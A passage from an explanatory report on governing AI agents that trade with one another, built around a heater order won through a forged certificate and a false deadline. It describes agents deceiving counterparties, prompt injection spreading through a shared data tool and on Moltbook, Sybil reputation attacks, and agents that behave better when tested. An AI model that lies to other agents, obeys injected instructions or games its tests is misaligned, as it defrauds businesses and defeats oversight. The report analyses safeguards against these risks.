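The study deals with persuasion most directly under deceptive bargaining. An agent might falsely claim to have finished a job, or behave honestly in several small deals and then cheat in a large one. It might also find a flaw in the other agent and build a strategy to exploit it, as the supplier's agent did when it learned how many refusals a buyer's model would tolerate. The evidence Reid and colleagues cite for bad-faith bargaining comes from simulations, so it doesn't show how common such conduct is in real trade.

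They trace the problem to the gap between what an owner intends and what an agent does. A supplier may have promised to deal fairly, but its agent chooses its tactics during the negotiation. The agent doesn't know the supplier's standards of conduct unless someone provides them, and it faces no real consequences for breaking them.

The study mainly suggests that companies define fair bargaining in their contract or the marketplace's terms, and doesn't define it itself. A marketplace could, for instance, permit bluffing about the lowest acceptable price but ban invented deadlines. The terms could also name an arbitrator, specify what counts as evidence, and give both sides time to cancel large orders.

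A cancellation period would be the most effective remedy for the false deadline. The retailer's agent could order at once, compare offers the next day and cancel if a rival charged $82. It would also burden honest suppliers, since a buyer could reserve stock from three of them and cancel two of the orders.

Other safeguards depend on shared technology. A marketplace could record each agent's past conduct, or let agents prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. For example, a buyer could prove that it has enough money without revealing how much it has.

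Reid and colleagues don't examine cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. Their analysis of bargaining therefore covers a certificate that the heater supplier's agent invented by itself, but not one that the sales manager forged and gave to the agent, even though the retailer would see the same document in both cases.

Their example of a purchase that goes wrong involves no deception. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. A second check before the purchase would have prevented this, but not the heater order, which stayed within its limits.

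### Where nobody is in charge

In an open environment, an agent may not be able to tell an honest mistake from an attack. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. The deceivers won 70% of games between agents, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In other research, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate among agents cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Games and debates are only rough guides to trade, but they suggest that models trained to cooperate are poor at spotting a group member that isn't cooperating.

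Harmful text can also reach agents that have never dealt with each other. In the study's example, many companies' agents use the same community-run tool for market data. An attacker adds instructions to the tool's replies but leaves the data correct. Some agents obey the instructions, and others include them in summaries for colleagues or partners. Within hours, the text has reached dozens of unconnected companies.

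The example is hypothetical, but attackers have already tried something similar. Researchers counted 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, the social network for agents. The site also let anyone edit existing posts, so a post that was harmless when checked could later contain an attack.

A dishonest trader can also fake its own references by registering many identities that vouch for one another, which is called a Sybil attack. A buyer's agent that looks up the trader's reputation then sees praise from customers who appear independent. On Moltbook, researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. Owning many agents isn't fraud, but a system that gives each agent a vote would give more votes to people who own more agents.

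Reid and colleagues describe two ways for a company to operate under these conditions. It can restrict its agent to narrow tasks and harmless actions, as the hardware chain Bunnings might with an agent that helps customers choose products. This is safer but rules out most negotiation. Alternatively, it can give its agent more freedom and have it look for counterparties that follow the same voluntary standards. They call this polycentric governance because several independent authorities share the work.

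A company should treat unknown agents as untrusted. It can cap what its agent may spend with a stranger, require more checks as the stakes rise, and stop dealing with an agent that behaves oddly. It can also treat everything a remote tool returns as data, never as instructions. Other protections need shared systems, including signed tools, identities that link each agent to its owner, and software that looks for clusters of fake accounts.

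### What nobody has built yet

Most of those shared systems don't exist on a useful scale. The technical standards for digital identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare the gap with website security before Let's Encrypt, a free service that made encryption certificates almost universal. They suggest a government-funded standards body might fill it, but report that none has taken on the job. Cancelling an identity is also hard, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might still accept it.

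When a language model summarises other agents' experiences for a reputation system, it tends to give praise more weight than criticism, so a seller that cheats one buyer in ten might look more trustworthy than its record justifies. The study found no working system that both corrects for this bias and resists fake identities.

Testing is also an unsolved problem. The retailer can't test its agent properly against the supplier's because it can't inspect or copy the supplier's agent, and the supplier has little reason to lend it. The study proposes shared test environments where companies enter their agents together. Tests there can show that an agent is able to mislead, but they can't prove that it never will, especially if it behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

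Companies share little information about failures they discover privately, so a tactic that one retailer has caught may still work on another. If a harmful message spreads across several platforms, no single operator can stop it everywhere. Reid and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what legal protection an operator would have if it shut down other companies' trade to contain an attack.

Much of this concerns a market that is still forming. The businesses the researchers consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and mostly gave narrow roles to agents that deal with the public. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate on the suppliers' behalf. The researchers argue that shared safeguards are cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on systems without them. That is plausible, but some safeguards would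 then be designed for problems seen only in simulations.

### Singapore's advice to deployers

Singapore's framework is more practical and covers dealings between rival agents in less detail. The digital development minister, Josephine Teo, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, received feedback from more than 60 companies and published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May, with an update on 5 June.

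The advice has four dimensions:

- Assess and limit the risks before deployment, for instance by giving an agent only the tools it needs.
- Make people meaningfully accountable, with named responsibilities and human approval for important or irreversible actions.
- Use technical controls, test agents before launch and monitor them afterwards.
- Give users the information and training to use agents responsibly.

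One of the case studies shows how a company can match an agent's freedom to the risk of each task. Dayos, a business software company, lets its agent close simple IT requests such as password resets, which make up 60% of requests. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

IMDA recognises that human approval can become a formality. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, since fast approvals and few rejections may mean nobody is reading the proposals. Like Desai and Riedl, it prefers software-enforced limits to instructions in a prompt.

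The framework covers agents that a company buys in much more detail than agents it meets. Under the framework, a retailer that rents its buying agent should set out the vendor's obligations in the contract, ask what the agent can do and how it handles data, and insist on features such as a log of the agent's actions. If the vendor can't provide them, the retailer should choose another vendor or restrict the agent. By default, the drug company MSD confines agents in purchased software to that software vendor's system, so they can't act freely across the rest of MSD's data.

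The framework gives the retailer less help with the supplier's agent. The May revision added risks that arise when several agents interact, including misunderstandings, conflicting goals and pricing agents that drift into collusion. It also warns that outcomes become harder to predict when agents interact across company boundaries. But its list of these risks doesn't include an agent lying to another company's agent. The framework does address prompt injection elsewhere, so it covers the hidden instruction better than the false certificate or deadline.

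A case study from Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, comes closest to showing how to protect an agent from strangers. Employees read outsiders' messages before the company's public-facing agent receives them, and remove attacks and intrusive questions. This could stop an instruction embedded in a message if a person can see it, but a retailer would save little work by using an agent if its staff had to read every supplier's message.

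IMDA states that organisations "remain accountable" for their agents' decisions and actions. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations are legally accountable even though compliance with the framework is voluntary. In the heater order, both companies are deployers, so the supplier is accountable for its agent's lie and the retailer for its agent's decision to rely on it. The framework doesn't specify how they should divide the $9,000, which is left to contract and liability law.

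### Standards work in the United States

The US effort began with the technology that agents share. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the programme's aims as wide adoption of agents, secure operation on users' behalf and smooth interaction between systems.

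NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three parts. First, NIST will write voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards and represent the United States in international standards bodies. Second, it will look for what stops agent protocols from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds open-source development. Third, NIST will research how agents can prove their identity and how to test their security.

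At the start of the initiative, NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also invited companies to sessions about particular industries. These were requests for advice, so they created no duties for either company in the heater order.

The planned security tests could do more to protect buyers from deception than the work on identity. NIST wants them to help consumers compare products and engineers improve protocols. If the tests measured how often buying agents obey hidden instructions, retailers could choose more resistant agents, and vendors would have a reason to improve theirs. However, the stated aims don't mention false claims or sales pressure, and an agent that does well on a security test could still accept a forged certificate.

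### What each company would have had to do

None of the three would have required anything of the retailer or the supplier. The table shows what each would have recommended.

| Framework | To the retailer | To the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Have a person approve large orders; filter incoming messages; keep signed records | Give its agent clear standards of conduct; monitor it; keep signed records |
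| Singapore | Limit what the agent can do; require approval before payment; check the vendor's terms | Test the agent before launch; monitor it; answer for its actions |
| United States | Nothing specific at launch | Nothing specific at launch |

The advice to suppliers would help most when the supplier is honest. If its agent had started inventing deadlines, the supplier could discover this by testing the agent or checking the logs, and then correct it. A supplier willing to profit from invented deadlines has no reason to follow voluntary advice.

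The retailer's precautions don't depend on the supplier acting in good faith. Filters might catch the hidden instruction. Human approval would help with the other two tactics only if the approver questioned the supplier's claims. The Australian study's arbitrators and cancellation periods would give the retailer a better chance of getting its money back, but only if the marketplace adopted them.

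### Does it help to know who lied?

Verifying a company's identity doesn't stop it from lying, which limits work on agent identity just as it limits A2A's checks. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents deal only through trusted systems, but warn that this doesn't make the other party trustworthy.

Reid and colleagues note that an agent without a lasting identity can cheat one buyer and approach the next as somebody else. Penalties such as bad ratings, bans and court judgments can only be applied to someone who can be identified.

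Suppose a supplier earns an extra $800 each time it invents a deadline, and buyers discover one in ten of these lies. The supplier then earns $8,000, on average, for each lie discovered, so a ban will deter it only if losing the account costs more than that. The ban costs about $50 if the supplier can open a new account for that price, but it could cost far more than $8,000 if the account belongs to a verified company with years of good ratings.

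The identity has to belong to the supplier as well as its agent, because the supplier can replace an agent in minutes. The supplier could also close its company and register another. The Australian study suggests allowing each person only one basic credential, perhaps tied to a state document or phone number, but notes that such checks are hard to apply at scale. The checks would also make it easier to link a person's purchases across shops, unless the system revealed only what each seller needed.

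Even a perfect identity system would not increase the share of false deadlines that buyers notice. If they noticed only one in a thousand, a ban would have to cost the supplier more than $800,000 to deter it. The marketplace operator sees more of the trade than a single retailer does, so it could do more to raise that share.

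## Conduct rules, certification and insurance for agents

A marketplace has to decide which bargaining tactics are dishonest before it can ban a supplier for using them. Custom and professional rules settle much of this for human negotiators. Agents have no comparable custom, so at least one AI company has begun to work out rules for them. Certifiers also test agents, and insurers sell cover for their mistakes.

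### Rules for negotiating

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers get a good deal for a client while respecting a fair outcome. The newspaper cited people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company is studying "negotiation norms" for models that bargain with one another, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. Colliander adds that Anthropic has considered how often an agent should check with its user and how far it should distrust other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic has also explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

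Lawyers' practice partly answers the question of how often an agent should check with the person it works for. In the United States, the client decides whether to accept a settlement, but the lawyer doesn't ask about every sentence of the negotiation. A buying agent could likewise bargain alone and bring the purchasing manager the final offer. But approvals that users passively click through may create only an illusion of oversight, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading AI companies. The agent might do better to consult the manager whenever a supplier's claim has changed its choice. She would then learn that it was about to order because of a ten-minute deadline, and could question the deadline.

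The right amount of distrust depends on how many sellers are dishonest. In the scam-website tests by Wu and colleagues, a warning reduced deception by 24 percentage points and successful purchases on legitimate sites by 3 points. If one seller in 100 is a fraud, the warning would prevent about 0.24 deceptions per 100 sellers and lose about three purchases from honest sellers. It would be worthwhile only if a deception costs at least 12 times as much as a missed purchase. A $9,000 order for heaters with a forged certificate would easily meet that threshold, but a slightly overpriced book would not.

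A payment mandate shows what an agent may buy, and a signed statement of the agent's rules could also show how it may bargain. Suppose the supplier had signed a rule against invented deadlines and its agent invented one anyway. The supplier could show that it never asked for the lie, and the agent's vendor would find it harder to blame the supplier's instructions. The retailer would benefit only if it could see the statement, at least in a dispute.

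### What lawyers may say to the other side

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. These forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person, including the other side in a negotiation. The official commentary adds that, by convention, people don't usually treat a claim about the price a client would accept as a statement of fact. Lawyers also have no general duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side.

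Applied to agents, these rules would allow the supplier's agent to bluff that $90 is its lowest price and to keep quiet about its willingness to accept $80, but not to send a certificate it knew was false. The invented deadline is less clear. "My client will withdraw this price in ten minutes" resembles a bluff because it concerns the client's intentions, while "Another buyer is about to take the last 100" is a false statement of fact. A rule for agents should probably forbid both, because the exception for bluffing assumes a listener who expects it, and how an agent reacts to a bluff depends on its model. The rules' broader ban on dishonesty and deceit would cover a hidden instruction, even though it isn't a statement of fact.

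The word "knowingly" creates a problem when nobody at the supplier knew what its agent had written. A rule for agents could instead require that every factual claim about the goods or about rival buyers match something in the owner's records. Ordinary software could check some claims before the agent sends them, such as a certificate number or a price's expiry date. The penalty would have to reach the supplier, because an agent, unlike a lawyer, has no licence to practise that it could lose for lying.

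Companies that worry about getting worse deals from a well-behaved agent may have little to lose, judging by Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange. Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone else get a book they liked too. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Colliander, and upgrading from Anthropic's cheapest model to Opus made about six times as much difference. However, the experiment varied how considerate the agents were, not how truthful. Some considerate agents knowingly accepted books that their users ranked lower so that everyone would leave with one, 凤凰网 reports. A rule against lying would not require that sacrifice.

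### Does loyalty to a user permit deceiving others?

An agent may also fail its own user by serving the company behind it. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford, propose a legal duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy consumer agents, beginning in regulated fields such as health care and finance. The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay a judgment. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that judges would create the duty from existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent directly, so they want Congress to legislate. Companies would have to:

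- disclose commercial ties, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent
- avoid steering users to their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user
- use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user consents to more
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions

The first duty would require Meta to tell users about any fee it earns when Muse completes a sale. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough, because a user rarely sees the options an agent rejected. They also expect few lawsuits, since a user who unknowingly pays for a more expensive hotel loses too little to sue. Because the heater retailer is a business, it would gain little from the proposal and would still depend on its contract with its agent's vendor.

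All four duties protect the agent's own user, and a vendor could treat loyalty as permission to deceive everyone else. If inventing a rival bid of $82 would save the retailer $800, an agent that served only the retailer's interests would do it. A defender of this approach might compare the market to poker, where a player who refuses to bluff loses, and argue that an honest buying agent leaves its owner worse off if suppliers' agents lie.

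The law doesn't accept this reasoning from people. A lawyer owes the client loyalty but still may not lie to the other side, and an employee who commits fraud for an employer is personally liable for it. Poker is also a poor comparison because its players agree to the deception and know its limits. The customer who buys a heater hasn't agreed to any deception, and the heater may burn her. Deceit can also harm the user, since a supplier that discovers the invented bid might cancel the sale. Loyalty is better understood as a duty to pursue the user's interests by honest means. Honest agents are at a disadvantage when others deceive, which is a reason to enforce the honesty rule on both sides.

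An agent often uses its user's own login details, so a seller can't distinguish it from the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose credentials that would show the seller who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the agent may do. A supplier could then confirm that a buying agent had authority to spend $9,000, but not that it was telling the truth about a rival bid.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

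Someone has to check that agents follow conduct rules. One of the most developed certificates for agents is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup, launched in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

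A vendor first decides which of its agents to certify. AIUC then looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and helps to close them, which usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped to develop the standard. An outside auditor checks the vendor's policies, processes and operational controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, another auditing firm, says that the auditor must review production code, settings and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make it misbehave. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months if the agent is retested at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

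In July 2026, AIUC sent the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, a *Response to Consultation* that uses an unauthorised refund to illustrate the controls. The vendor must show that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits, and that a log records each tool use. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. A buying agent that passed would be less likely to exceed its $10,000 limit, but the manipulated heater order was for $9,000, which is within that limit.

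AIUC says a certificate shows that an agent met specified criteria but doesn't guarantee safety, and that the company using the agent remains accountable. It also warns that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has set up the product properly. For example, the vendor of the supplier's agent might hold a certificate for its own configuration, and the supplier might then add an instruction to sell as many heaters as possible. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what the audit covers. He advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit included.

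Agents also change after an audit. AIUC lists changes that should lead a company to reassess an agent, including a new model version, new instructions, new tools, higher spending limits and new dealings with other agents. Testing every three months is frequent for an audit, but a vendor could change the model the day after a test and trade for nearly three months before the next one. A marketplace could require vendors to report such changes, and could suspend the certificate until the agent had retaken the affected tests. This rule would still depend on vendors' honesty, because a buyer can't see which model is writing a vendor's messages.

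### Testing how an agent treats other agents

Adversarial prompts test whether an outsider can make an agent misbehave. A retailer can use the results to choose a buying agent that resists hidden instructions. The results are much less useful for judging a supplier's agent, which could withstand every attack and still invent deadlines. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that tests of financial agents should cover "agent-to-agent interactions", but it did not say that AIUC-1 requires this or mention honesty towards the other agent. No current certificate appears to test whether an agent deceives other agents.

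Developers' security work has the same emphasis. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that train models to rank their owner's instructions above text from strangers, and that run separate software to flag likely attacks. It also describes a design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a short program and tracks where each piece of data came from. For the heater order, the program might collect three bids, compare the prices and choose the lowest. A supplier's message could fill in a price but not remove the comparison step, so an instruction to ignore other bids would have no effect. CaMeL would still accept a false claim about the heater where the program expected a fact. The Forum also acknowledges that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks.

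A basic test of a selling agent's honesty would not be hard to design. The examiner could give the agent a file stating that the price is good for a week and that no laboratory has tested the heater, then pose as a buyer, ask whether there is any hurry and whether the heater is safe, and count the false answers. Some trials should put the agent under pressure, since Li and colleagues found that agents short of stock sent more misleading emails. A clean result would still leave some doubt, because an agent that lies in one negotiation out of 100 has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a lie.

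The agent may also recognise the examiner and behave better than usual. Undercover buyers on a real marketplace would reduce this problem, and so would checks on a random sample of completed sales. AIUC recommends judging agents by records of their inputs, actions and results, because the reasoning a model displays may not be how it reached its decision. For example, an examiner with the messages and the supplier's price file can show that a deadline was false without knowing why the agent invented it.

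The Project Swap researchers think agents may need certification similar to that of US stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price. They think agents may also need a test of whether they have understood their client. Anthropic had found that agents often ranked books differently from their users, so this test addresses a real weakness. It would protect the agent's own user, unlike the honesty test, which would protect everyone else.

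### Who pays the examiner

Vendors choose their auditors and pay for the audit, and Zeltser worries that auditors competing for repeat business will look less closely. He is more concerned that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with credit rating agencies, whose income came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

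AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. The summary of the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, which features co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, makes the same case for insurance-backed testing. The argument is sound for losses that lead to claims, such as a leak of customer records, but much weaker for an agent that uses false deadlines to overcharge buyers. Few buyers would notice, so the insurer would pay almost nothing and have little reason to fail the agent.

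A marketplace could reduce the conflict by assigning the auditor and paying for the audit out of its fees. This would stop vendors from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It would also help small vendors, which might otherwise lose access to the market because they can't afford an audit of more than 50 controls. The marketplace could require only the honesty test from them while their orders are small. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside audits and warns that reliance on a few certifiers could create "correlated false confidence". If many marketplaces accepted the same certificate, a flaw in its tests would affect them all.

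### Insurance for agents' mistakes

Armilla, a startup like AIUC, also sells cover. In 2025 it launched a policy through Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, that pays a business's damages and legal costs if someone sues over an AI tool that performs worse than it did at an initial assessment. Ordinary policies may offer less protection than before, because since January 2026 US insurers have had standard clauses for excluding claims about generative AI from general business liability cover.

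Liability insurance pays when the insured company owes someone money. If a burned customer had a good claim against the selling agent's vendor, the vendor's insurer could pay even if the vendor could not. The insurance would do little to help the retailer recover its $9,000, because a retailer can rarely recover such a loss from a vendor it has no contract with.

Liability policies also generally exclude harm that the insured company intended. The supplier's insurer might pay the retailer if the supplier's agent forged the certificate on its own, but would probably refuse if the sales manager forged it. The retailer loses the same amount either way, but is less likely to be paid when the supplier is more to blame. The insurer would also have a reason to argue that a person at the supplier knew about the forgery.

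The retailer could instead insure itself. Many businesses already have crime policies that pay when a fraudster tricks an employee into sending money. If the policy's wording refers to an employee, it might not apply when the fraudster tricks an AI agent. The retailer should ask its insurer to cover a deceived agent explicitly, including for payments the agent had authority to make.

Insurers will find these losses difficult to price. Suppose an insurer covers 500 retailers and expects 1% of them to lose a $9,000 order each year, for a total of $45,000 in claims. If all the buying agents run on one model and a seller finds a trick that works on it, all 500 retailers could lose an order in the same weekend, and the claims would total $4.5 million. AIUC suggests that financial institutions and authorities track how many firms depend on the same model. It also wants firms to classify incidents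 and near misses in the same way, and Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to report agents' harmful actions to the Federal Trade Commission. Both of these measures would give insurers some of the loss records they lack.

### When a deposit deters lying

A supplier could put money at risk before it trades. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for agents that own no assets. Each agent would build a record of its performance on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, and could stake that reputation as collateral, losing reputation if it defaulted. The paper also proposes holding payments in escrow until software has verified that the seller has done its part. This suits a computing job whose result software can check, but software cannot confirm that a thermostat is safe from a delivery receipt.

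A reputation deters a supplier only while it wants to keep trading under the same name. Cash works even on a supplier that plans one last fraud, and it remains available to victims after the supplier has disappeared. Suppose a marketplace holds a deposit from each supplier and keeps all of it after one proven lie. Like the loss of an account, the loss of the deposit deters lying only if it costs the supplier more than this amount:

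total gain from the lies ÷ chance that someone proves at least one of them

The table uses the same figures as before, a gain of $800 from each false deadline and a 10% chance that the buyer can prove any one lie. The difference is that the supplier's agent can now lie to several buyers before the marketplace can react.

| Buyers deceived | Supplier's gain | Chance of losing the deposit | Deposit must exceed |
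|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 | 10% | $8,000 |
| 10 | $8,000 | 65% | about $12,300 |
| 50 | $40,000 | 99.5% | about $40,200 |

An agent can negotiate with 50 buyers at once, so a deposit based on a single order would be too small. A deposit of $40,200, for example, could fully refund only four buyers who had each paid $9,000 for uncertified heaters. The marketplace could raise the deposit as a supplier opens more negotiations, or limit the number of negotiations until the supplier's earlier buyers have had time to complain.

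Wrong decisions would cost honest suppliers money. If a marketplace wrongly found a lie in one order out of 10,000, a supplier with 1,000 orders a year and a $40,200 deposit would lose about $4,000 a year on average, or $4 per order. That average is tolerable, but a single wrong decision could ruin a small firm, so a supplier should be able to appeal before it loses the money. Buyers might also make false accusations to collect the deposit. Limiting each buyer's payment to its proven loss would reduce that temptation. The rest of the deposit should go to a neutral fund, because a marketplace that kept it would profit from finding suppliers guilty.

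Deposits also favour large suppliers. If borrowing costs 8% a year, a $40,200 deposit costs about $3,200 a year, or $3 per order for a supplier with 1,000 orders a year. A supplier with 20 orders a year that never negotiates with more than one buyer at a time might need only the $8,000 deposit, but that would still cost $32 per order. The small supplier could buy a surety bond instead, as many US states require car dealers to do. The bond's guarantor promises to pay victims up to a fixed amount and can then recover the money from the supplier. Because the guarantor loses money if the supplier can't repay it, it has a reason to test the supplier's agent before issuing the bond.
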